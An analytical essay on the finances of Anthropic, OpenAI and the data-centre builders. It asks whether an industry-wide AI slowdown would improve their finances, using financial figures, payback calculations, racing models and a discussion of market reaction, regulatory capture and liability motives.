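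Against this, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under arrangements with no fixed sum, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

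Anthropic could end some of these contracts early. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that it can end its lease with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but that its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Reuters examined an earlier total of $518 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of it or would have to pay whether or not it used the capacity. Many of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can cut or cancel their spending at any time, and five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

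### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not published accounts, so outsiders rely largely on documents that reporters have seen. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion that year. The company spent $19.18 billion on research and development, and its cost of revenue, mostly inference, was $7.5 billion.

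OpenAI has since grown quickly without getting close to a profit. Its revenue rose by roughly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. It spent about $2.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and about $2.09 in the third. The third-quarter loss was about $13.5 billion if employees' stock is included, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*.

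OpenAI also keeps less of its revenue than Anthropic does after the cost of serving customers. Its gross margin, the share left after that cost, was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. The comparison with Anthropic's 85% is rough because companies count costs differently. OpenAI has far more free users, with about 50 million of its more than 900 million weekly users paying for a subscription.

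In a presentation prepared in July, OpenAI forecast $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, $856 billion of spending on computing and $262 billion of other costs, a shortfall of $278 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. In February it had told investors that computing would cost about $600 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Forecasts from early 2026, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, had OpenAI spending nearly $440 billion on training by 2030.

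The Information reported in December that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (*OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). Early in 2026, OpenAI had forecast $25 billion and $57 billion, so the two-year total has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, but more of it falls in 2026. The expected improvement in 2027 depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion. That forecast is uncertain, because in October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

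OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and according to its own financial model, this money could run out in 2028. By December it was still trying to close a funding round reduced to $20 billion and had given investors more time to decide. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
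| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Operating loss, including stock pay | $0.6 billion | About $13.5 billion |
| Computing costs to the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion committed | $856 billion planned |

The two figures in the last row add up to about $1.3 trillion, the same total that a Bloomberg Opinion column gives for OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined spending through 2030. The total includes both contracted and planned spending. OpenAI's plan grew by more than $250 billion in five months and could shrink again, but Anthropic would have to pay much of its share even if its sales stopped growing.

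### The case that the money will not come back

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the technology business, has argued since 2024 that AI is a bubble. In June 2026 he wrote that the hyperscalers needed "at least $2 trillion in brand new revenue by 2030" to justify their capital spending. He could mean a total, which would average about $440 billion a year from mid-2026 through 2030, or a yearly rate, which would be far more demanding.

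That is close to another estimate in the same essay. Zitron starts with a prediction by Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the company would sell $1 trillion of its latest chips. Zitron estimates that these chips would fill data centres with about 30 gigawatts of computing equipment, and that the owners would need to earn about $435 billion a year by renting it out. He appears to assume a rent of $12 million a megawatt, but that would bring in $360 billion. Either figure is far more than the demand he found. He put OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2026 at $50 billion, guessed that Anthropic's would be similar, and found only a few billion dollars of other demand, excluding the hyperscalers' own.

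Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Slowing Down*, had earlier given a higher requirement of $3 trillion or more by the end of 2030. He started from 190 gigawatts of planned data centres and Huang's estimate that each gigawatt costs $80 billion to $100 billion. He gave the total cost as $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but multiplying those figures gives $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion. His total is therefore too low for the capacity he assumed, but he overstated the cost by much more in assuming that developers will build everything they have planned, because they have already delayed or cancelled some projects.

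Both calculations mainly concern the owners of data centres. If Zitron is right, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle have the most to lose. Of the four executives who called for a slowdown in September, only Hassabis works for one of these companies. Anthropic and OpenAI rent data centre capacity, and Zitron estimates that they account for half or more of the future revenue that the hyperscalers have under contract, or around $748 billion.

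The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, made a more cautious version of the argument in its annual report in June. It warned that the hyperscalers' commitments were outpacing their earnings and free cash flow. Without forecasting disappointing returns, it said they "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing".

Competition could also prevent the AI companies from charging enough to recoup their spending. Within eight days in July, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released cheaper rivals to the leading models, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and was competitive with it at coding. Moonshot planned to release its model, Kimi K3, with open weights, which would make it hard for other companies to charge high prices for similar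 work.

Business customers have started to turn to cheaper alternatives. Companies pay for AI by the token, a short piece of text. Bloomberg Opinion reports that in a September survey of 200 companies, open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the tokens businesses used, up from 23% a year earlier. Microsoft and Meta, both major customers of Anthropic, have cut their internal use of Claude and turned to their own systems to save money.

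Price cuts have had a noticeable but modest effect on Anthropic so far. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, while total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Lower prices also don't necessarily reduce margins. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40%, through a lower price and greater efficiency, while preserving the company's margins. OpenAI has also cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers, but its margins are much lower.

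### The replies

Customers are already paying far more for AI than sceptics expected. The research firm Exponential View estimated that AI revenue outside China was $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $21 billion of depreciation on AI data centres and chips (their cost spread over the years they are used). Zitron objects that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone reported $33.4 billion of depreciation in that quarter. But his figure covers everything those companies own, including Amazon's warehouses, whereas Exponential View tried to isolate the equipment bought for AI.

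Zitron is more convincing when he complains that Exponential View did not publish the data behind its estimate and left out Meta. The margin was also thin, since the remaining $4 billion had to cover electricity, staff and interest. Depreciation will keep rising, so revenue has to grow quickly just to keep up with purchases already made. If all of the $210 billion that the four largest spenders invested in the third quarter went on equipment that lasts six years, it would add nearly $9 billion to each quarter's costs over that period.

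A key assumption of Exponential View's is that computing equipment lasts six years. If old chips become worthless sooner because better ones arrive, the true yearly cost is higher. Some evidence suggests that older equipment still finds users. Earlier in 2026, xAI could not use Colossus 1, the first of its two giant data centres, and handed it over to Anthropic, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Anthropic was so short of capacity that its services often failed.

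This shortage is evidence against the claim that nobody needs the data centres. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its supply of computing power, and the high price it paid for short-term capacity in the third quarter supports this. ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argued that the company's revenue directly follows its available computing power. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, and its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion.

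Friar's figures, which imply that each gigawatt brought in about $10 billion a year, are less reassuring when compared with construction costs. At Huang's prices, a new gigawatt would need eight to ten years of such revenue to cover its construction, not counting electricity or staff. The ratio can improve, though. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, before expensive short-term deals lowered the figure again. The shortage may also be ending, as The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates in December.

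The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* criticizes Zitron's record. In the summer of 2024, he wrote that generative AI was peaking or had already peaked, and could not do much more than it was doing. Models then improved faster than before, and the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell to about a thousandth of its earlier level. He also suspected Anthropic of inventing its revenue. The company has since reported even higher figures in a securities filing, where false figures would bring serious legal penalties.

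These failures are a good reason to distrust Zitron's view of what the technology can do and whether people will pay for it. They have less bearing on his figures for debt and capital spending, and he obtained OpenAI's accounts for 2025. Even The Argument doubts that coding alone is a big enough market to justify all the planned capacity, and it says that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could easily bankrupt the loser. It also cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that OpenAI made money serving GPT-5 but replaced it before recovering its development costs. That analysis is better evidence of a problem than Zitron's figures in the trillions, because it follows the costs and revenue of one real product.

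### A payback calculation

In July, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 and end that period with yearly revenue of $350 billion. If it meets that forecast, how long would it then need to earn back the $278 billion?

The answer requires an assumption about research, staff and everything else apart from serving customers. If training takes two-thirds of the computing budget, as in the forecasts from early 2026, these costs average about $165 billion a year up to 2030. They will presumably be higher at the end of the period than at the start, so assume that they level off at $200 billion a year. From 2031, then:

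cash earned in a year = (gross margin × revenue) − $200 billion

The table gives the year in which OpenAI would finish earning back the $278 billion.

| Revenue growth after 2030 | 40% gross margin | 50% gross margin | 60% gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never | 2058 |
| 10% a year | 2039 | 2036 | 2035 |
| 20% a year | 2036 | 2034 | 2033 |

With growth of 10% and a margin of 60%, for example, revenue in 2031 is $385 billion and gross profit is $231 billion, which leaves $31 billion after other costs. The surplus rises each year, and the running total passes $278 billion in 2035. OpenAI's margin in early 2026 was close to 40%, but the company expected it to reach between 52% and 67% in later years.

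The calculation favors OpenAI because it leaves out interest, the money spent before 2026 and any return to investors for waiting. Its most important assumption is that revenue will reach $350 billion in 2030, which would require growth of about 77% a year from $36 billion in 2026. If revenue grew by 60% a year, it would reach only $236 billion in 2030. Even at a 60% margin, gross profit would then be about $142 billion, or $58 billion less than the other costs for that year. OpenAI would have to cut research or raise even more outside money.

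Anthropic's computing commitments are easier to cover. They average about $106 billion a year to the end of 2030. Marketing and partner fees took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If that share holds, revenue must average about $131 billion a year to cover those fees and the committed computing power, before staff pay. In October, Anthropic's run rate (roughly a recent month's sales times 12) was $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month. Revenue therefore needs to grow by about 60% and stay at that level. At the recent pace, that growth would take months.

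Anthropic could still fall short if customers move to cheaper models. Amodei said in December 2025 that he has to arrange capacity years before he knows what it will earn, and that arranging too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it. He said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its expectations, meaning it sees only about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse.

It is also easier for Anthropic to pay its bills than to justify its share price. PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company's $965 billion valuation in May required a gross margin of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. With a margin below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of the company's value fell by 70% to 81%. Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion, so its new shareholders could lose heavily even if it pays every supplier.

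### Where "unsustainable" fits

OpenAI spends about twice what it earns and expects to need outside money for years, and investors have become slower to provide it. Nobody knows whether it could eventually repay them, because that depends mostly on its growth between now and 2030, which nobody can forecast well for a company whose revenue has been tripling.

The word does not fit Anthropic on present evidence, because the company holds more cash than it is due to pay for computing over the next year and its losses are small relative to its revenue. But it has bet very heavily on further growth, and a long slump in demand would make its commitments a serious threat to the company.

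Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta may never earn a good return on their data centres, but they can absorb a bad investment and can slow their purchases. SpaceX's other revenue gives xAI some of the same protection, though with more debt. Oracle and the smaller firms that rent out chips are much more exposed, because they have borrowed heavily, relying on promises from a few customers.

The premise is therefore strongest for OpenAI and weak for Anthropic. Anthropic made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the last full quarter before Amodei published his essay in September.

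## Whether a slowdown would improve the companies' finances

The second premise of the argument from capital spending is that a slowdown across the industry would ease the companies' financial problems. A company that is losing money heavily could still gain nothing from slowing down, because it must keep paying for computing power it has already ordered and may lose customers to rivals. Amodei's proposal would also save companies less than a full stop would, because it would let them keep training models.

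### Where savings could come from

Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on training, research and running Claude internally. If it trained fewer models, it could rent fewer chips or use the same chips to serve customers.

A slowdown could also give each model longer to earn back its cost. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and brings in $500 million a month after the cost of serving customers. A company that replaces it after five months loses $500 million, while one that sells it for eight months makes $1 billion. Epoch AI found that OpenAI replaced GPT-5 before recovering its development costs, which suggests the problem is real. But the gain disappears if customers will not keep paying the same price for an ageing model.

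Many customers don't need the newest models, as Mikhailov argued. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) describes businesses that mostly use AI for basic tasks that older models already handle. But it adds that several models can do most business work equally well, so businesses choose the cheapest. A company may therefore earn very little from an old model even if customers are satisfied with it.

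The customers who are content with older models may also matter less to revenue. PYMNTS cites an index by the finance company Ramp in which the top 1% of businesses supply the vast majority of the AI companies' business revenue. If those heavy users want the best model available, revenue from the other 99% won't protect a company that stops improving its models. Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. But both companies own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI and are still trying to build frontier models themselves.

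The largest gain could come from moving computing power to paying customers. Anthropic, which is short of capacity for customers, describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Gan (2026) quotes this phrase in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, but also notes Anthropic's warning that its leased equipment might not suit its needs if they change. A data centre built for training might be poorly suited to serving customers.

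Waiting can also reduce the share of a company's computing power that research uses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a model in which a company's computing power doubles every six months, and so quadruples in a year. In that model, a company that starts a year late can follow the same research path with one eighth of its capacity instead of one half, which leaves more for customers. But this works only if the company keeps adding capacity during the delay, so it would get no relief from spending on data centres. According to the argument from capital spending, that relief is what the executives want.

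### What a slowdown could cost

Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, asked who would pay for the infrastructure if the AI race slowed, since the leases, debts and power contracts would remain (The Straits Times, *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*). IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic could not get out of about 80% of the computing commitments that Reuters examined.

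A slowdown could also disappoint investors. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, an analysis for Axios, Mills (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have a financial incentive to move fast because they must keep offering better models to justify their valuations. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. To profit from that investment, the leading companies will have to outpace their competitors and stop customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models.

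Karpf says Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. Today's models presumably could not win most of it, so investors who believe the figure are paying for models that don't exist yet. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a 1% fall from that level would cost its shareholders $15 billion. That is about two and a half times what the company spent on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The company would not lose this money, but its executives own shares, and it would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount again.

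Anthropic's account of its business also counts against the premise. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it won't slow down alone. A company that expects faster research to decide who wins has a strong commercial reason to avoid falling behind.

### When slowing down pays

A simple condition brings these gains and losses together. Suppose a company cancels its planned training for a year. Slowing down pays if:

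S(1 − f) + r·f·S > m·L

S is planned spending on training, and f is the share of it that the company must pay even in a slowdown, so the first term is the money it no longer has to spend. The company recovers r dollars for each committed dollar by reselling the capacity. L is the revenue it loses to rivals, and m is its gross margin, so m·L is the gross profit it loses.

Suppose a company planned to spend $20 billion and has already committed 80% of it. Its gross margin is 50%, and slowing down would cost it $10 billion of revenue. If nobody will buy its spare capacity, it saves the uncommitted $4 billion but loses $5 billion of gross profit, leaving it $1 billion worse off. If it recovers 50 cents on each committed dollar, it gets back another $8 billion, for a total of $12 billion against the same $5 billion loss. It would break even by recovering about six cents on the dollar, so in this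 example slowing down can improve the company's finances even if it finds only a poor use for the spare capacity.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. The company spent $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and had a margin of 85%. If 80% of that spending was unavoidable, stopping all this work would have saved the company money only if it lost less than $1.4 billion of revenue, or 9% of its sales in the period. If it could have recovered half of the unavoidable spending, the limit would have been $4.2 billion, or 26%.

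The value of r might be well above 50 cents for a company that is turning customers away. In that half-year, Anthropic took in nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers. Extra capacity would probably earn less than this average, but it could still earn more than it cost. The rental market was also tight in October. CNA's *AI stocks bounce back after bruising selloff; CoreWeave jumps on Goldman upgrade* reported that Goldman Sachs expected a shortage of computing power to help CoreWeave, a cloud company, earn more from each megawatt. If the shortage is now easing, r will fall.

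The condition also explains why a modest slowdown could leave a company better off financially than a halt. A company that cannot resell its committed capacity saves nothing by leaving it idle, so it could cancel only the uncommitted fifth of its training, save as much as it would by stopping completely, and lose fewer customers.

### Why companies would gain more by slowing together

Companies racing to win a market can spend much of its value on the race. Suppose three companies compete for a market that will bring the winner $90 billion of profit before research costs, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total research spending. If two of them spend $20 billion each, the third does best by spending $20 billion too. Together they then spend $60 billion competing for $90 billion. The table shows each company's expected profit after research costs.

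| Research spending | Company that acts differently | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| All three spend $20 billion | None | $10 billion |
| One cuts its spending to $10 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| All three cut to $10 billion | None | $20 billion |
| All agree to $10 billion, but one spends $20 billion | $25 billion | $12.5 billion |

If only one company cuts its spending, it loses $2 billion and each rival gains $6 billion. If all three cut, their chances of winning stay the same and each saves $10 billion. But as in the prisoner's dilemma, once they have agreed to cut, any one of them can gain another $5 billion by cheating.

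Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a more detailed version. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies choose how much computing power to put into research. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce the danger before a racing company will accept it:

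(companies × monthly discount rate) + (value of a head start × number of rivals × prize's share of the industry's value)

With Gan's figures, this is (3 × 0.25%) + (7.5% × 2 × 0.5), or about 8.3% a month. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that 8.3%. If a common rule slowed all three companies equally, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because none would fall behind the others. The result does not measure real companies, because Gan assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and chose the value of a head start so that the companies in the model would put half their computing power into research. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, which might provide much of the financial gain from a slowdown.

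The condition for a single company also helps explain why a joint slowdown can pay when slowing alone does not. A company that slows alone loses many customers to its rivals, but those rivals are still eager to rent its spare chips. If all the companies slow together, each loses fewer customers, but they all have spare capacity and its price falls. In the earlier example, the company with $20 billion of planned training might lose $30 billion of revenue by slowing alone and recover 50 cents on each committed dollar. It would gain $12 billion and lose $15 billion of gross profit, leaving it $3 billion worse off. In a joint slowdown, it might lose only $4 billion of revenue and recover just 10 cents on each committed dollar. It would then gain $5.6 billion and lose $2 billion of gross profit, leaving it $3.6 billion better off even though its spare capacity is worth much less.

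Safety advocates describe the same dilemma in terms of danger rather than cost, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In Gan's model, when one company cuts its research almost to nothing, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The one company's cut achieves 27% of the reduction in catastrophe risk that a common rule would.

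A company that only wants to save money will be tempted to cheat on a slowdown even when it knows that its rivals have slowed down, whereas one that is sufficiently afraid of the technology mainly needs to know that they have. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), studies a race between two companies that both face ruin if the technology goes wrong. When the danger is low compared with the profit from advancing, each company keeps going whatever the other does, but when the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop as long as the other stops too.

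Secrecy makes either kind of agreement harder to keep. A later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a company can hide its best systems for a while before deploying them. The longer it can hide them, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Outside inspectors could reduce this problem, but they would help companies seeking savings as well as those seeking safety. To protect only the savings, inspectors could limit their checks to how much computing power each company used for research.

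A contract to slow down also legally resembles a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains that American courts could treat an agreed pause as competitors restricting output, which they usually condemn without examining its effects. A company that paused independently would face little of this risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that courts could see a pacing agreement as a way of slowing innovation.

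An agreement among AI companies to slow research would differ from an oil cartel, which raises prices by selling less oil. The AI companies could sell more of their existing service. If they all moved chips from training models to serving customers, prices might even fall, and the harm to customers would be a longer wait for better models. As with an oil cartel, though, the companies would gain little if producers outside the agreement could supply something similar.

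### How close the cheaper rivals are

Open-weight developers are the most obvious outsiders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days their models took to match scores that the leading closed models had already reached. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

Earlier estimates were somewhat longer. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for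 open models, but Epoch AI's earlier estimate was similar, at four months. These groups used different tests, so the drop from their figures to Raschka's may not be a real change.

The closed companies would lose almost all of their 93-day lead if they released their next models 90 days late and Moonshot kept to its schedule. Amodei later proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, which might delay releases by less than 90 days. Open-weight developers might also slow down if they depend on copying the leaders.

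Rivals would do the most harm if customers saw little difference between the models. The best open-weight model in Mozilla's September comparison scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that brought Anthropic its rapid growth. It also describes a fear that AI models will become interchangeable, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' margins.

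So far, heavy use of open-weight models has not necessarily brought their makers much revenue. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were open-weight in August 2026. Closed models took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, although that figure is now old. A model that can be downloaded may also still be expensive to run. Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3, for example, needed at least 64 specialised chips. Customers who found a closed model slightly better might therefore stay with it for some time, but the companies could not count on this through a slowdown of a year or two.

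### How investors reacted in September

Investors' early reaction was negative. On the Monday after Amodei's essay, shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, closed 10.72% lower, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】全球AI核心決策層認同AI需放緩，日韓科技股齊暴跌* (2026). The South Korean memory chipmaker SK Hynix lost 6.35%. In the United States, an index of chip companies was down 6% during the day, Nvidia 3.5%, and the chip-equipment makers Lam Research and Applied Materials 8% and 7%.

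The fall in chip shares gives some support to the idea that a slowdown would improve AI companies' finances. Chipmakers lose revenue when AI companies spend less on chips, so investors seem to have believed that a slowdown would reduce spending. The fall in SoftBank's shares is harder to reconcile with that idea. SoftBank owned about 13% of OpenAI, according to The Tribune's *Global AI stocks slide as tech leaders call for a slower development* (2026), so its shares should have risen if investors had expected OpenAI to gain more from lower costs than it lost in growth. But Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which was bad news for SoftBank whatever happened to AI research.

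Shares of Amazon and Meta each fell more than 1.4% during the day, although a slowdown might have eased their own heavy spending. Some software stocks rose, including ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday. IBTimes Australia's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* suggests that slower progress might protect these companies from being replaced by AI.

The reaction did not last. The Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, lost more than $600 billion on 14 and 15 September, then gained $3 trillion by the end of the following week. The Business Times' *AI whiplash jolts stocks as sentiment lurches from fear to greed* credits much of the recovery to excitement about a new personal assistant from Meta. Mint's *Chip stocks surge* also mentions lower bond yields and analysts who still expected strong spending on AI. Investors may have decided that no slowdown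 would happen. Deutsche Bank had said on the Monday that it was difficult to imagine companies slowing down while their rivals did not.

September's falls were also small compared with others that autumn. Chip shares fell more than 11% in one week in October after bad news about inflation. Nvidia lost nearly 23% in a week in November during a scandal over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, then rose 31.5% in a day when he returned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). In such a volatile market, a one-day fall is weak evidence of a slowdown's long-term effects.

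### Who would gain

Nvidia has the clearest reason to oppose a slowdown, because its customers would spend less on its chips. It would keep some of those sales if AI companies used more chips to serve their own users, but it would do better if they also bought chips to develop new models.

A slowdown would reduce the pressure on Meta to keep up with its rivals' spending, which had worried its investors for much of the year. But a rule that slowed everyone equally would make it harder for Meta to catch up. Its shares rose 11% on 21 September because people liked its assistant, so it may be able to profit from AI without the most advanced model.

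A slowdown could help or hurt Google. Siegler wrote in August that Google had again fallen behind the leading AI companies, and a slowdown that bound only those companies would give it time to catch up. But Google also supplies chips to Anthropic, so it would lose business if Anthropic needed less computing power. It also needs the savings from a slowdown less than companies that depend on investors do.

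Anthropic could gain a lot from a joint slowdown because it is ahead and has more demand than it can serve. It also earns a large margin on each extra dollar of revenue, so losing a customer is expensive. It would gain most if the slowdown also held back open-weight developers, which The American Conservative considers possibly the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic. If those developers were not held back, Anthropic could lose both its lead and the growth that its shareholders paid for.

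OpenAI would save the most relative to its revenue. In 2025 it spent $19.18 billion on research and development and kept about 43% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. If half of that spending was for computing and OpenAI could avoid only a fifth of the computing bill, stopping training would have saved about $1.9 billion. That equals the gross profit on $4.5 billion of revenue, about a third of OpenAI's total, compared with 9% for Anthropic on similar assumptions. But OpenAI also depends more on new investment. If a slowdown made investors expect less growth, the company could lose more in funding than it saved on training.

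## Other commercial motives: rules, liability, flotation and publicity

Even if a slowdown wouldn't save AI companies money, their executives could have other self-interested reasons to call for one. Critics have accused them of wanting rules that keep competitors out, protection from lawsuits, a better price for their shares, and free advertising. A company could have any of these motives without being short of money.

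### Rules that keep competitors out

In September Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers by citing a 1971 paper in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Critics who accuse the AI companies of regulatory capture think the companies want rules that they can afford to follow but newcomers cannot.

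The cost of inspection could weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A competitor with $1 billion in annual revenue would have to spend a fifth of it on the same service.

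In October 2023, long before the present dispute, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on X of trying to capture the regulation of AI. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so it had something to lose from strict rules. Sacks made a similar charge in September 2026. In a post that Townhall reproduces, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that they needed evaluators to police competitors who were not even at the frontier.

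Chinese commentators see the same motive. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing technology research institute, says the American executives want to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers for other firms. Liu Dian of Fudan University adds that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and tests, while smaller ones would struggle. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in defending Chinese open-weight models, but it also reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, which suggests the American executives do have competition to fear.

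Critics also object to the proposed inspectors. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative points out that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. These ties are a good reason to let a government choose the evaluators, but weaker evidence that Anthropic wants inspection in order to hurt its competitors. Karpf, by contrast, worries that evaluators would have too little power over Anthropic itself, because bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties.

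Defenders reply that Amodei wants to spare small companies. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asks for lighter rules for those not working at the frontier, and his November outline covers only companies at or near it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software engineer at Tech Trenches, answers that a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. The exemption would therefore protect a small company only until it became a serious competitor. But a safety law could hardly avoid this, because a model from a new company can be as dangerous as one from Anthropic. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha accepts that smaller companies would bear the costs but thinks it would be stranger to let each company decide for itself whether a dangerous model is ready for release.

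Amodei's proposed speed limit fits the theory badly. The company with the best model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research, and its competitors could catch up in that time. The rule would therefore hurt the leader most, and Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei proposed it.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Under product liability law, manufacturers must pay for harm caused by their defective products. Sacks called slowing down good business partly because Anthropic and OpenAI would face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

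Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to investors, supports part of this. In it, Anthropic says that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

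Fear of lawsuits explains why a company would make its own models safer, but not why Anthropic would want OpenAI to slow down too, since Anthropic would not normally have to pay for OpenAI's accidents. In a prospectus passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. This suggests that each company has a financial interest in its competitors' caution.

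The best reply to Sacks is that this motive depends on the danger being real. A company that fears lawsuits over a cyberattack must believe its models could help cause one. His argument is a reason to doubt that the executives are altruistic, but it makes their warnings about cyberattacks more credible.

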